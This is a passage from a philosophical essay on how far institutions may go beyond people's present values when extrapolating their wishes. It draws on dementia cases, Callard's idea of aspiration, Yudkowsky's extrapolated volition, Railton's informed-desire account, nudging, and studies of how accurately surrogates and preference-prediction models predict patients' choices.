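Paul's objection is also weaker against a standard about treatment than against one about outcomes. A student who has no idea what it is like to be a different sort of person can still know that she wants to hear about the possibility before she pays. Staff can tell her how often people change careers after the course, and put her in touch with some who did and some who didn't. None of this requires her to imagine the new life from the inside. Paul suggests that people can make such choices by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like, and applicants will differ on that.

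### Dementia as a test

Philosophers have argued most about earlier and later selves in connection with dementia, where the change can be drastic and nobody chose it. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues build on Ronald Dworkin's case of Margo, who has serious and permanent dementia and seems happy, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*. Suppose Margo once said that if she developed dementia, she would not want treatment for a life-threatening illness. She now has such an illness and asks for treatment. Should her doctors follow the earlier wish or the later one?

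Dworkin would go by a person's former values once she has lost her sense of her life as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska thinks this sets aside the present person too soon, since many people with Alzheimer's disease still value things and can say why. In later work she requires only the capacity to care about something. Rebecca Dresser goes further and thinks that matters such as privacy and dignity don't affect the welfare of many patients who can no longer care about them.

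Franklin-Hall objects that Dworkin and Jaworska both give all the authority to one perspective at a time. In his example, Ms. Bell used to think it important to keep certain heirlooms in the family, but now happily gives them away to neighbors. On Jaworska's view, her old wish has no force while she still cares about other things. If at 88 she no longer cares about anything, the old wish regains its force. Franklin-Hall finds it strange that her interest in the heirlooms should disappear and return, since surely what matters is how she relates to that particular value.

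He therefore asks, for each value a person has stopped holding, whether she is *answerable* for the change. She is answerable if she can still understand what she used to value and why, so that it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. In that case her present view is a revision and replaces the old one. If dementia has destroyed that understanding, she has not revised the value, and it still bears on her interests alongside whatever she cares about now. Mr. Amato, who once thought privacy essential to living with dignity, now wanders half-dressed around his care home without minding. If he can no longer appreciate why privacy mattered to him, it is still to some extent in his interest for the staff to keep him clothed.

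When a person's old and new concerns conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining her as she was just before her illness and asking what she would want. This earlier self can see her present life, sympathizes with its priorities, and knows that she is about to take her impaired self's place. He limits the conclusion to what is good for her, so it doesn't follow that others may always impose it, particularly if doing so would cause her serious distress.

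Most graduates of a course are nothing like Mr. Amato. Franklin-Hall's example of an ordinary change of values is Don, who meant to stay a bachelor and is now delighted with his wife and child. Don finds his old outlook alien, but he can still see what attracted him to it, so his new values are his own. Staff could ask graduates to explain their old career aims in terms that their earlier selves would have accepted. Nobody should dismiss the new aims of graduates who can do this as the institution's work. This test of answerability helps to show whether the new values are the graduates' own, but it doesn't show whether the staff behaved well, because graduates could pass it even if the staff had deceived them into enrolling. Franklin-Hall sets aside the question of manipulation in a footnote.

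Toomey and colleagues surveyed 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51, recruited online, to learn what ordinary people think about cases like Margo's. They randomly assigned each participant to decide for their own future self, their best friend or a stranger called Robin. Participants first considered a future in which the patient had lost substantial cognitive abilities and then developed an illness that would be fatal without treatment. Those deciding for themselves or their friend said whether that person would want to be treated. For Robin, the researchers assigned a preference at random.

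Participants watched a 30-second time-lapse video of nature, which represented the passing years. They then read that the patient, now in their 70s, had Alzheimer's disease and the second illness, and wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before. Some read that the patient was emphatic about this, and the rest read a milder version. Each percentage is the share of participants who would follow the later preference.

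| Who the patient was | Later preference was to refuse treatment | Later preference was to accept treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 64% | 78% |
| Their best friend | 63% | 77% |
| Their own future self | 54% | 59% |

Most participants sided with the later preference in every case, but by a much smaller margin when they imagined themselves as the patient. The researchers had predicted this gap only when the patient was emphatic, but it appeared with both wordings. Participants were also more willing to say that other people with dementia were still their "true selves" than to say it of their own future selves.

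The design makes these results hard to interpret. To keep the story plausible, the researchers described patients who now wanted treatment as generally happy and those who now refused it as generally depressed, so some participants may have been responding to the patient's mood. The patients had also not put their earlier wishes in writing, and the sample was not nationally representative. Still, the gap suggests that staff who decide for someone else may set aside that person's earlier wishes more readily than the person would want.

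The participants in the bottom row of the table were healthy people deciding in advance how others should treat them, the kind of choice the standard concerns, and more than half chose to have their later self's wishes followed. Franklin-Hall likewise imagines people who insist, "Just let me be who I am at that time." Judging from the initial vantage point therefore doesn't always mean enforcing the initial preference. The earlier self may prefer to leave a decision to the later one, in which case staff who follow the later wish also respect the earlier one.

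### Asking to be changed

Staff can respect the values people arrive with and still educate them, because the standard asks how people would *wish* to be treated, given those values, and people often wish to change. A student who arrives bored by poetry, for example, may wish to learn to enjoy it. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything, but he would like to care a little more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does. He expects that spending more time with Gail will gradually make his outlook more like hers. If he does so for that reason, he is acting on a wish he already has.

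Giang knows what he is aiming for, but many students have only a vague idea. The philosopher Agnes Callard has tried to explain how they can still be acting rationally. She calls working to acquire a value that one does not yet fully grasp *aspiration*. One of her examples, mentioned in The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her book *Aspiration*, is a person who takes music appreciation classes and works to keep herself awake. She can't yet hear what is good about the music, so that cannot be her reason for going. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that she has a special kind of reason, which comes from knowing that her appreciation is defective and feeling the need to improve it.

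Callard applies the idea to colleges in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*. People can make progress by living up to the values they have, or by changing themselves in ways those values call for, such as becoming more patient because they think they ought to be. Callard argues that a liberal arts education is a model case of aspiration and shows that there must be another kind of progress. The student cannot work out from her existing values what she will come to care about.

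This answers the objection but makes consent harder to specify. An aspiring student can agree to a direction and a method, but not to a particular result, because she doesn't yet understand it. She might want a teacher to make her listen to difficult music for a year and argue with her about it, but be appalled if he made her like it by mocking classmates who didn't. Another student in the class may only want the credit. The teacher can set her the same work, but she hasn't asked him to change what she loves.

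She doesn't have to agree to all of it at the start, either. Thomason's review, also titled *Aspiration*, describes Callard's account of how people decide to become parents. They daydream about it, read, and watch other people's children while thinking about having their own, and they say "let's go for it" in the middle of this longer process. This somewhat weakens Paul's objection, because the earlier self can learn about the new life gradually. An institution's staff can likewise let people try a little, ask whether they want to continue, and make it easy to stop.

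*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, grants that she is describing something real but calls her theory "more baffling than enlightening". The reviewer complains that her aspirants don't actually want to do what they are doing and only respect it intellectually. Many people do learn about music because they already enjoy some of it and want more. Staff don't need to decide which description is right, because either kind of student can tell them what she came for.

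The idea of aspiration is dangerous if staff apply it to people who have not applied it to themselves. "You can't appreciate this yet, but you will" may be true, but an instructor would also say it to keep a doubtful student in class until she stopped doubting. He would then be relying on her future approval to justify keeping her there. That reasoning justifies continuing only while the student gives it as her own reason for being there.

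To get applicants' consent to being changed, the staff of the invented course would have to tell them that people's career aims often shift, roughly how often and in which direction, and what the staff do that might cause it. Some applicants will want the change, and others will accept the risk for the rest of the course. A few may want to come but with some protection, much as Fernando does with his pension. One of them might ask that, if she decides to leave her job, the staff advise her to wait until she has been home for a month before resigning.

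## How far to go beyond what people now believe and value

Few people leave instructions as clear as a request to wait a month before resigning. For everyone else, staff have to imagine what the person would want, and they can improve the imagined person as much as they like. They could imagine her knowing one more fact or every fact, and also being calmer, wiser and kinder. Philosophers call this *idealization*. Salamon's wording gives conflicting guidance on how much of it to allow, since it refers to an extrapolation but also to the student's initial vantage point.

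Suppose Ruth comes to a tutoring center three weeks before a chemistry exam and asks for tricks for recognizing each type of question and knowing which formula to use. Although she hasn't asked to understand the chemistry, her tutors think she would value that understanding far more if she had ever experienced it, and they may well be right.

### Two readings of the standard

On what I'll call the *plain reading*, the tutors ask how Ruth, exactly as she is, would want tutors who disagree with her to behave. She would probably want them to teach her the tricks, tell her if they think she is making a mistake, and not secretly work a theory course into her sessions.

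On the *stepwise reading*, the tutors start from Ruth as she is and imagine improving her a little at a time, taking only steps she would accept. She would accept learning what is on the exam, but might not accept becoming someone who cares less about grades.

Extrapolating in small steps has the same weakness as consulting only a person's present self. Each slightly different Ruth may approve the next step, until the tutors are consulting someone whose wishes would appall the original Ruth. A reader of Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on such theories, suggests taking "baby steps each of which ratifies the next", but thinks this quickly becomes less useful once the first few steps have fixed the most obvious problems.

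Salamon's standard relies on initial values, so Ruth, as she is when she arrives, should have to accept every step and where the steps lead. The two readings are then nearly the same, because the steps she would accept are part of how she wants the tutors to treat her. Some students would ask to be pushed as hard as possible, and others would allow almost nothing. The plain reading comes first because it determines how many steps the tutors may take.

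### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky offers three terms for what can go wrong as an extrapolation gets longer, though he calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. He calls the person's actual decision "ground zero" and marks three distances beyond it:

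- At *short distance*, she would readily agree with the wish if someone explained it.
- At *medium distance*, she would need a lot of education and argument, after which the wish would seem massively obvious.
- At *long distance*, she would find the wish blankly incomprehensible. She wouldn't even be annoyed by it, because she would have no idea what it meant.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or there might be a 30% chance that you will, depending on things nobody can work out today. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Your volition about bananas is muddled if you would not want the banana once you had it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it.

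A wish as easy to understand as wanting a banana is close, but it can still be muddled or spread. Ruth's wishes would be muddled if she would resent being taught tricks because they taught her nothing, and also resent being taught theory because it didn't get her through the exam. They would be spread if she were as likely to become a lawyer as a chemist.

Distance also depends on what a person is used to. If Fred's hatred faded, he would wish not to kill Steve, and that wish is at medium distance. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would regard this as a short extrapolation, no stranger than learning which box holds the diamond. Education shortens distances in a similar way. Something that would take a year to explain to Ruth in September might take one sentence the following June. The tutors can wait and ask her in June instead of acting in September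 on the answer they expect.

Yudkowsky thinks that as distance and spread increase, positive advice should lose force much faster than warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. An institution can apply this by taking care not to close off things that people may later want, even when it should not push people towards them.

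### The rule for friends

In these terms, Yudkowsky's warning about extrapolating a friend's wishes is a rule to extrapolate only a short distance. His two reasons, that people guess badly and that they like to meddle, reinforce each other. A helper who guesses badly but has no urge to meddle would make random mistakes, sometimes by leaving the friend alone, while one who likes to meddle will tend to err toward interfering and feel that he is being kind. Learning more about the friend helps with the guessing but may make the meddling worse, since the helper has more he can use to justify interfering.

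Yudkowsky exempts a superintelligence from the rule, saying "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies". He doesn't explain why each of his two worries wouldn't carry over directly, but the reasons are easy to see. An AI with a full readout of someone's brain would have to guess far less, and it would not have inherited our ancestors' desire to run other people's lives. Like Fred's genie, it also couldn't safely just do what people asked.

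Even so, if the AI's extrapolations become too chaotic, he wants it to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He is also uneasy about extrapolating far beyond what people now believe and value. He could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, he writes, "but I would want there to be a comprehensible reason".

The rule for friends also applies to an institution run by people. Its staff are no better than anyone else at reading minds, and they have the same urge to interfere, often along with a budget or a cause that benefits when they do. Yudkowsky applies the rule beyond friendship when he says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. A tutoring center has seen hundreds of students like Ruth and may predict her reactions better than her friends can, but its staff still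 have the urge to interfere. Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as an exception that society recognizes, and he calls such exceptions dangerous, so a primary school may go further than a college, but its staff should be nervous about doing so.

Staff who use the AI as a model would also learn not to argue with people or show their reasoning. This habit suits staff badly, because Ruth could not correct a tutor who worked that way. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to "shut up and help" because he feared that if it argued or showed its reasoning, people would stop working out their own philosophies and ask their volitions for answers.

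### The fully informed self

Philosophers have gone far beyond what people now believe and value, mostly to explain what makes something good for a person. Getting what you want can be bad for you, so many of them have looked to what you would want if you were better informed.

In Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a person confronts her desires with the relevant facts, clearly and repeatedly, in a process he calls "cognitive psychotherapy". A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it. A craving for cigarettes would fail the test if it faded whenever she thought hard about lung disease.

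Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, uses an adviser instead, in an essay he first published in 1986. The method goes like this:

1. Take an actual person, A, with all his ignorance and confusion.
2. Imagine A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances.
3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, supposing that he were about to find himself in A's position. His own present desires are beside the point, since someone who knows everything has no use for a map.
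4. Find the facts about A and his situation that lead A+ to this answer. These facts are what make the thing good for A.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus knows this and how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids, but would still want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place.

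Lonnie-Plus knows far more than any real person, but a pharmacist could give Lonnie the same advice. If the pharmacist said "you're dehydrated, and milk will make it worse", Lonnie would probably put down the glass. Distance measures how far advice is from what the person receiving it now believes and values, not how much the adviser knows. An institution can therefore know much more than the people it serves and still stay at short distance, provided it can explain itself to them.

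Railton also describes how Lonnie might manage without an adviser. He drinks the milk, feels worse, happens to see a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles and recovers. After a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton thinks people often learn their interests by trial and error like this, and ordinarily judge them better than third parties do. He admits that the process is unreliable and that some people never discover their most basic interests. In another of his examples, an undergraduate who thinks he is cut out for mathematics takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. His college only had to let him take both courses, without extrapolating what he would come to want.

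Becoming A+ can distort a person's view of his old self. Suppose A would rather die than become less intelligent than he has been. A has not declined so far, but A+ is vastly more intelligent and would see becoming A again as the decline he dreads. A+ may therefore want to die if he becomes A, which is terrible advice for A. This problem comes from the enormous gap between them, since telling A one useful fact would not make him see his ordinary life as a catastrophe.

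Philosophers still debate Railton's account. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) is one recent criticism. But Railton is trying to explain what a person's good consists of, and a tutoring center doesn't need a theory of that to tell Ruth about her exam.

### Whether one self could compare every life

A fully informed Ruth would have to know what each of her possible lives would be like to say which would be best for her. In the 1990s, philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single self could know all of this.

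Reading a description of each life doesn't seem to be enough, because some things make sense only to people who have lived them. So perhaps the informed Ruth should live all the lives, one after another. But the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. A quiet life in the village where she was born would feel very different after she had been a surgeon and a film star, and she would learn little about how it feels to a woman who has never left. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. But she would have made each verdict from inside a different life, with different tastes, and she would still need a way to decide between them, which the memories alone don't provide.

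Rosati also worries about the adviser's authority. A person's character affects what she can appreciate, so an adviser who can appreciate everything must have a character quite unlike hers. Ruth could reasonably ask why she should care what someone so different from her prefers.

Defenders of full information can reply that rough comparisons are good enough. Nobody needs to survey every possible life to know that a day with a good book is better than a day of being attacked by baboons. This reply seems right, and it also explains why the objection has little force against a standard that goes only a short way beyond what people now believe and value. Ruth has to choose between two ways of spending three weeks, and she can try an hour of each. The objection does count against a tutor who tells her that a scholar's life would suit her best of all, since he has lived at most one of the lives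 he is comparing.

Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, raises two further problems for John Rawls's version, in which the ideal life for a person is the one she would prefer if fully informed and rational. One is that she may prefer different lives at 18, 50 and 85, simply because tastes change with age. Salamon's standard settles this because she is asked when she arrives.

His other problem deserves more attention from institutions. Even if the theory correctly identified the ideal life, the second-best life might not resemble it at all, so moving someone partway towards her ideal can make her worse off. Ruth might be best off with a year of patient study, but she has only three weeks. If the tutors give her the first three weeks of a year-long course, she could end up with neither the understanding nor the grade.

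### Why improve the person at all

David Enoch asks why philosophers who appeal to informed desires idealize people at all. Sobel (2009) explains the challenge in *Subjectivism and Idealization* with Enoch's example of a watch. Checking the battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to show a time that does not depend on it. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and a new battery would improve nothing. Many of these philosophers say that a person's desires make things good for her. Enoch thinks they have no justification for improving those desires unless they secretly believe that there are independent right answers, which the improved desires would be more likely to match.

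Sobel replies that information lets a person see what she is choosing. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream flavor someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavors, keep her equally hungry for each one, and vary the order, all to give her an accurate idea of what each flavor is like. No flavor has to be the correct choice, and the testers needn't know which one she is tasting.

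This is a good answer for facts and experience, and it covers every case in which an institution goes only a little beyond what people now believe and value. Enoch's question becomes much harder to answer when staff ask what a more mature or more serious student would want. They need a reason for choosing those improvements over others, and often the reason will be that a more serious Ruth would agree with the staff.

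Sobel's ice cream testers suggest a way to catch this. Staff could decide what a student should hear about a choice before considering which way that information is likely to push her. If they drop something after realizing it would push her the wrong way, they are no longer helping her learn what her options are like.

### Which better self to believe

Carlsmith used to treat a theory of this kind as his best guess about what people should value, but came to doubt that it could provide the authority many hope for. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain why to the present Carlsmith, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and to mention abstract jazz. He insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead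 would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies, and he asks whether anything makes galaxy Joe right about what Carlsmith should value.

He worries about *indeterminacy* because there may be many galaxy Joes. The order in which he reads books, or whom he happens to meet, could lead him to very different values, and these versions of him might still disagree even with full information.

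Joe runs into circularity when he tries to pick out the right version. He could use whichever method of improvement he now favors, but he may be mistaken or torn about methods too. He could use the method that an improved Joe would favor, but then he needs to know how to improve that Joe. It doesn't help much that a method produces someone who approves of it. Carlsmith notes that a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could later believe the brainwashing had shown him the truth. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a similar case, in which a pill would make you think it right to murder children. That wouldn't make the murders right or give you a reason to take the pill.

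Yudkowsky tries to avoid circularity by starting with improvements that don't mention the thing being defined. For example, you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, whereas it isn't useful to ask how you would define it if you were wiser. The extrapolation has to "climb the mountain of your volition from the foothills of your current self". This gives it a definite starting point, though Carlsmith would say that it could still proceed in many different ways.

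Carlsmith's last worry is that someone who always tries to do what an ideal self would do is passive, always obeying and never deciding anything. He describes a friend who was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, and who seemed to assume that he would then have to accept Voldemort's values. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse, because hypothetical selves can advise a person but the person decides whether to listen.

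These worries are less serious for a short-distance standard. The staff can avoid circularity by asking Ruth herself, as long as they ask before they have changed her much. Indeterminacy matters little for a single plain fact, since she will want to know about the exam whichever day she hears. It matters more in an intense week-long workshop, where the order of the sessions could affect what people end up wanting. Staff who choose that order can't honestly say they only helped each person discover what she already wanted.

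Even when staff go only slightly beyond what a student now believes and values, there is a real danger of making her passive, because she may believe them when they tell her what her better self wants. To disagree, she has to argue with an imaginary, superior version of herself whose wishes the staff decide. "I think you would enjoy this" is more accurate than "the real you wants this", and easier for her to answer.

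Carlsmith finds one imagined version of himself helpful, a ghost who can go anywhere and look at anything with unlimited patience, but who isn't much cleverer than he is and can't understand anything he couldn't. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. Its limits make him trust it more, because he knows what he is dealing with.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

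Governments and employers already use a version of this standard. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend changing how options are presented without removing any. A cafeteria might put fruit at the front, or an employer might enroll staff in a pension unless they opt out. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Thaler and Sunstein have an idealized judge in mind, although that phrase seems to refer to people as they are. They are concerned with decisions that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. A person with all of these would be close to Railton's A+.

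Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this approach in 2016, calling it *preference purification*. In their view, many behavioral economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to recover the agent's preferences by removing the errors the shell causes. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. People's preferences come from the same mental processes that the economists call faulty, and nothing guarantees that a consistent set of preferences would remain without those processes.

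A cafeteria customer might choose cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front. He may know all about both, have made no mistake in reasoning, and just want whichever one he sees first. If so, an economist who says that he *truly* prefers fruit has chosen one of his two preferences and called the other a mistake, perhaps because she thinks he should eat more fruit.

Sunstein has since defended the phrase by separating kinds of cases. A driver is better off by her own judgment if a GPS gets her to an address, because she chose the destination before she switched it on. Someone who wants to stop smoking may welcome help with self-control. He accepts that the phrase gives less guidance when people have no settled preference beforehand and the nudge helps create one.

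Infante and his colleagues are right about the cafeteria, and their argument is a serious problem for any attempt to work out a person's complete, error-free preferences. It is a much smaller problem for a standard that corrects one mistake at a time. Fred wants the diamond regardless of which box he sees first, and knowing that it is in box B helps him by his own standards. Staff can correct his mistake without assuming that there is a perfectly rational Fred inside him.

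An institution has to accept that sometimes there is no hidden preference to find. If Ruth would tick whichever of "exam technique" and "understanding" comes first on the enrollment form, she may not have a hidden preference for either. Yudkowsky allows for this even in his plan for an AI. He says that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and that nobody should force the procedure to give a confident answer. The center can tell Ruth that students tend to tick whatever is at the top, then talk through both options and let her decide.

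### Tricks or understanding

Ruth's tutors know that the examiners have changed the paper, and half of the marks now go to unfamiliar problems on which the tricks won't work. She would obviously want to know this, and telling her takes a few seconds. Once she knows, she may want to learn enough chemistry to attempt those problems, which is a short extrapolation from her request. But she might answer that she only needs a pass and half the marks will do. In that case the tutors' extrapolation was wrong, and they should teach her the tricks.

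The Ruth at medium distance has studied chemistry properly for a year and finds it obvious that memorizing formulas was a waste of time. The tutors may believe that Ruth would come to think this, and they may have met many students who did. They can tell her about those students, offer her a trial hour, and suggest that she come back after the exam. They should not spend her three weeks on what they expect her to want next year, because she does not yet agree and they can't make the case in the time available. If she hears all this and says "go on, then, make me understand it", they can go much further, because she has asked them to.

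The tutors can also avoid making chemistry harder for Ruth if she continues with it. Some tricks work on this exam but teach a false rule that a serious chemist would have to unlearn. A tutor who uses one can say where it fails. This adds almost nothing to Ruth's work now, so the tutors have reason to do it if they think it even possible that she will continue.

A distant extrapolation of Ruth, with thirty years of research behind her, might want her younger self to drop the exam and spend the three weeks on a question that the younger Ruth can't understand. Her tutors probably can't understand it either, and they can't check whether they have imagined the older Ruth correctly, so they shouldn't act on what she might want.

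An institution should therefore act only on wishes at short distance. It can offer people what they might want at medium distance, but should not arrange it for them. If a person is present and able to answer, staff can tell the two kinds of wish apart by giving her the explanation and seeing whether she agrees. The center may also refuse to teach tricks, as long as it says so on its website, where Ruth will see it before she pays.

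## How accurately informed wishes can be estimated

Ruth's tutors can find out what she wants by explaining the new exam and listening to her answer. Doctors can't do this with an unconscious patient, and a government can't do it with every citizen. In such cases, someone has to estimate what people would want if they could think clearly or knew more. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, most thoroughly in medicine, where families and doctors make these estimates every day.

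### How well families predict patients

When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors first look for an advance directive. Most patients have none, so a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to decide for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) describes the two main standards for these decisions. *Substituted judgment* means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able to decide. The *best interests* standard means choosing whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. Surrogates generally use it when they can't tell what the patient would have chosen.

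The two standards can conflict. A woman who dreaded nursing homes might have refused an operation that would prolong her life in one, even if her doctors think it would be good for her. Of the two, substituted judgment is much closer to Salamon's standard. It also extrapolates very little, since it takes the patient as she was and removes only the illness that keeps her from answering.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices. The studies used imaginary cases because an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction. In one case, patients imagined that a major stroke had left them in a coma, breathing through a machine, and that after a few months the doctor thought they were unlikely to wake. Patients said whether they would want the doctor to try to revive them if their heart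 stopped, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' treatment wishes no more accurately than next of kin did. Surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient also did no better than those who hadn't.

Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) collects studies that asked about conditions such as permanent confusion. Agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and half of the results fell between 64% and 75%. In one of these studies, from 1994, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were considerably more accurate. In another, from 1997, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values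 with a member of the research team. How people talk may affect accuracy, but these studies were small and their findings are inconsistent with the pooled result.

Talking seems to make surrogates more confident. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that research on prior discussions suggests they mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". It concludes that advance care planning, whether formal or informal, does not easily make people better at reporting their partner's wishes. Similarly, an instructor who has spent a week talking with a student may become more certain of what she wants without getting any better at predicting it.

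### Where the errors come from

Some surrogates know what the patient values and still choose differently. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some errors come from different attitudes to risk. A cautious husband may know that his wife hates depending on others and still refuse a dangerous operation that she would have accepted.

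Some surrogates aren't trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that five of the 26 surrogates interviewed said they decided by the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to their preferences. This suggests that surrogates' real decisions may match patients' wishes less often than their predictions do, but it doesn't explain the errors in studies that explicitly asked for a prediction.

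Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which roughly 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. Even someone who knew exactly what a patient wanted would therefore sometimes be wrong about what she would want months later, so surrogates can't reasonably be blamed for every case in the third they get wrong.

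In another way, the 68% overstates how well surrogates can predict patients' wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

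Statisticians correct for this with a measure called *kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case 97.5% of the patients said yes and 97.5% of the surrogates predicted yes, so they would agree about 95.1% of the time by chance (0.975² + 0.025²). They actually agreed 96% of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Across all four stroke scenarios the surrogates agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than 0.18, and for joining one type of clinical trial it was −0.02.

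*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates predict patients' preferences no better than chance. That is about right for some of the stroke scenarios but too strong in general. Still, an accuracy of 68% for surrogates means very little unless we know how accurate a stranger would have been.

Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008) conclude from the empirical evidence in *Substituted Judgment* that the moral basis for substituted judgment is unsound. The evidence does undermine one argument for letting families decide, which is that they know what the patient would choose. But a patient may have other reasons for wanting her husband to decide. She may trust him, or think the decision is his to make once she can't make it. Her wish for him to decide is a wish about how others should treat her, and measures of his accuracy don't account for it.

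### Predicting from what other people want

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a single rule based on opinion surveys. The surveys had suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it gives them even a small chance of an acceptable life, and don't want it otherwise. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise.

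The researchers applied the rule to those scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough detail. It was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates in the same scenarios were right 78.4% of the time. Both scores are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The test was fairly rough, since many scenarios said only that recovery was "unlikely" and the researchers had to decide how the rule should treat such wording. But the rule used no information about the individual patient, and it did as well as the surrogates, many of whom had lived with the patient for decades.

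If a quarter of patients would want treatment in a hopeless coma, a rule like this is wrong about every one of them. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), they would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, attitudes, experiences and treatment preferences in various scenarios. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with the people surveyed and estimate how likely she is to want a given treatment.

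Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first working patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. They used data on 1,811 people from a representative Swiss survey to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to appear in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%.

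This is more accurate than the partners were, but resuscitation is only one decision, and 70.6% is impressive only if the participants were fairly evenly divided about it. If two thirds of them wanted resuscitation, answering "yes" for everyone would be right about 67% of the time.

Surrogates would have to use these predictors, and 21 of the 26 in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* supported the idea. But many thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

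### Predicting from the person's own words

Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor objected that it would not respect a patient's autonomy even if accurate, because it relies on what similar people want rather than on her own values and reasons. In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised predictor. They would train a language model on material such as a patient's emails, medical records and interviews, then ask it what she would choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend the proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype, but thought it reasonable to expect personal data to make predictions more accurate, possibly much more.

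In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested part of this idea with GPT-4. They created 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on daily life, and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 correctly about 70% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 64% with 10 sample choices and 53% with 5, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. It was most accurate when the two treatments were very different, but a patient's family would need the least help with those choices.

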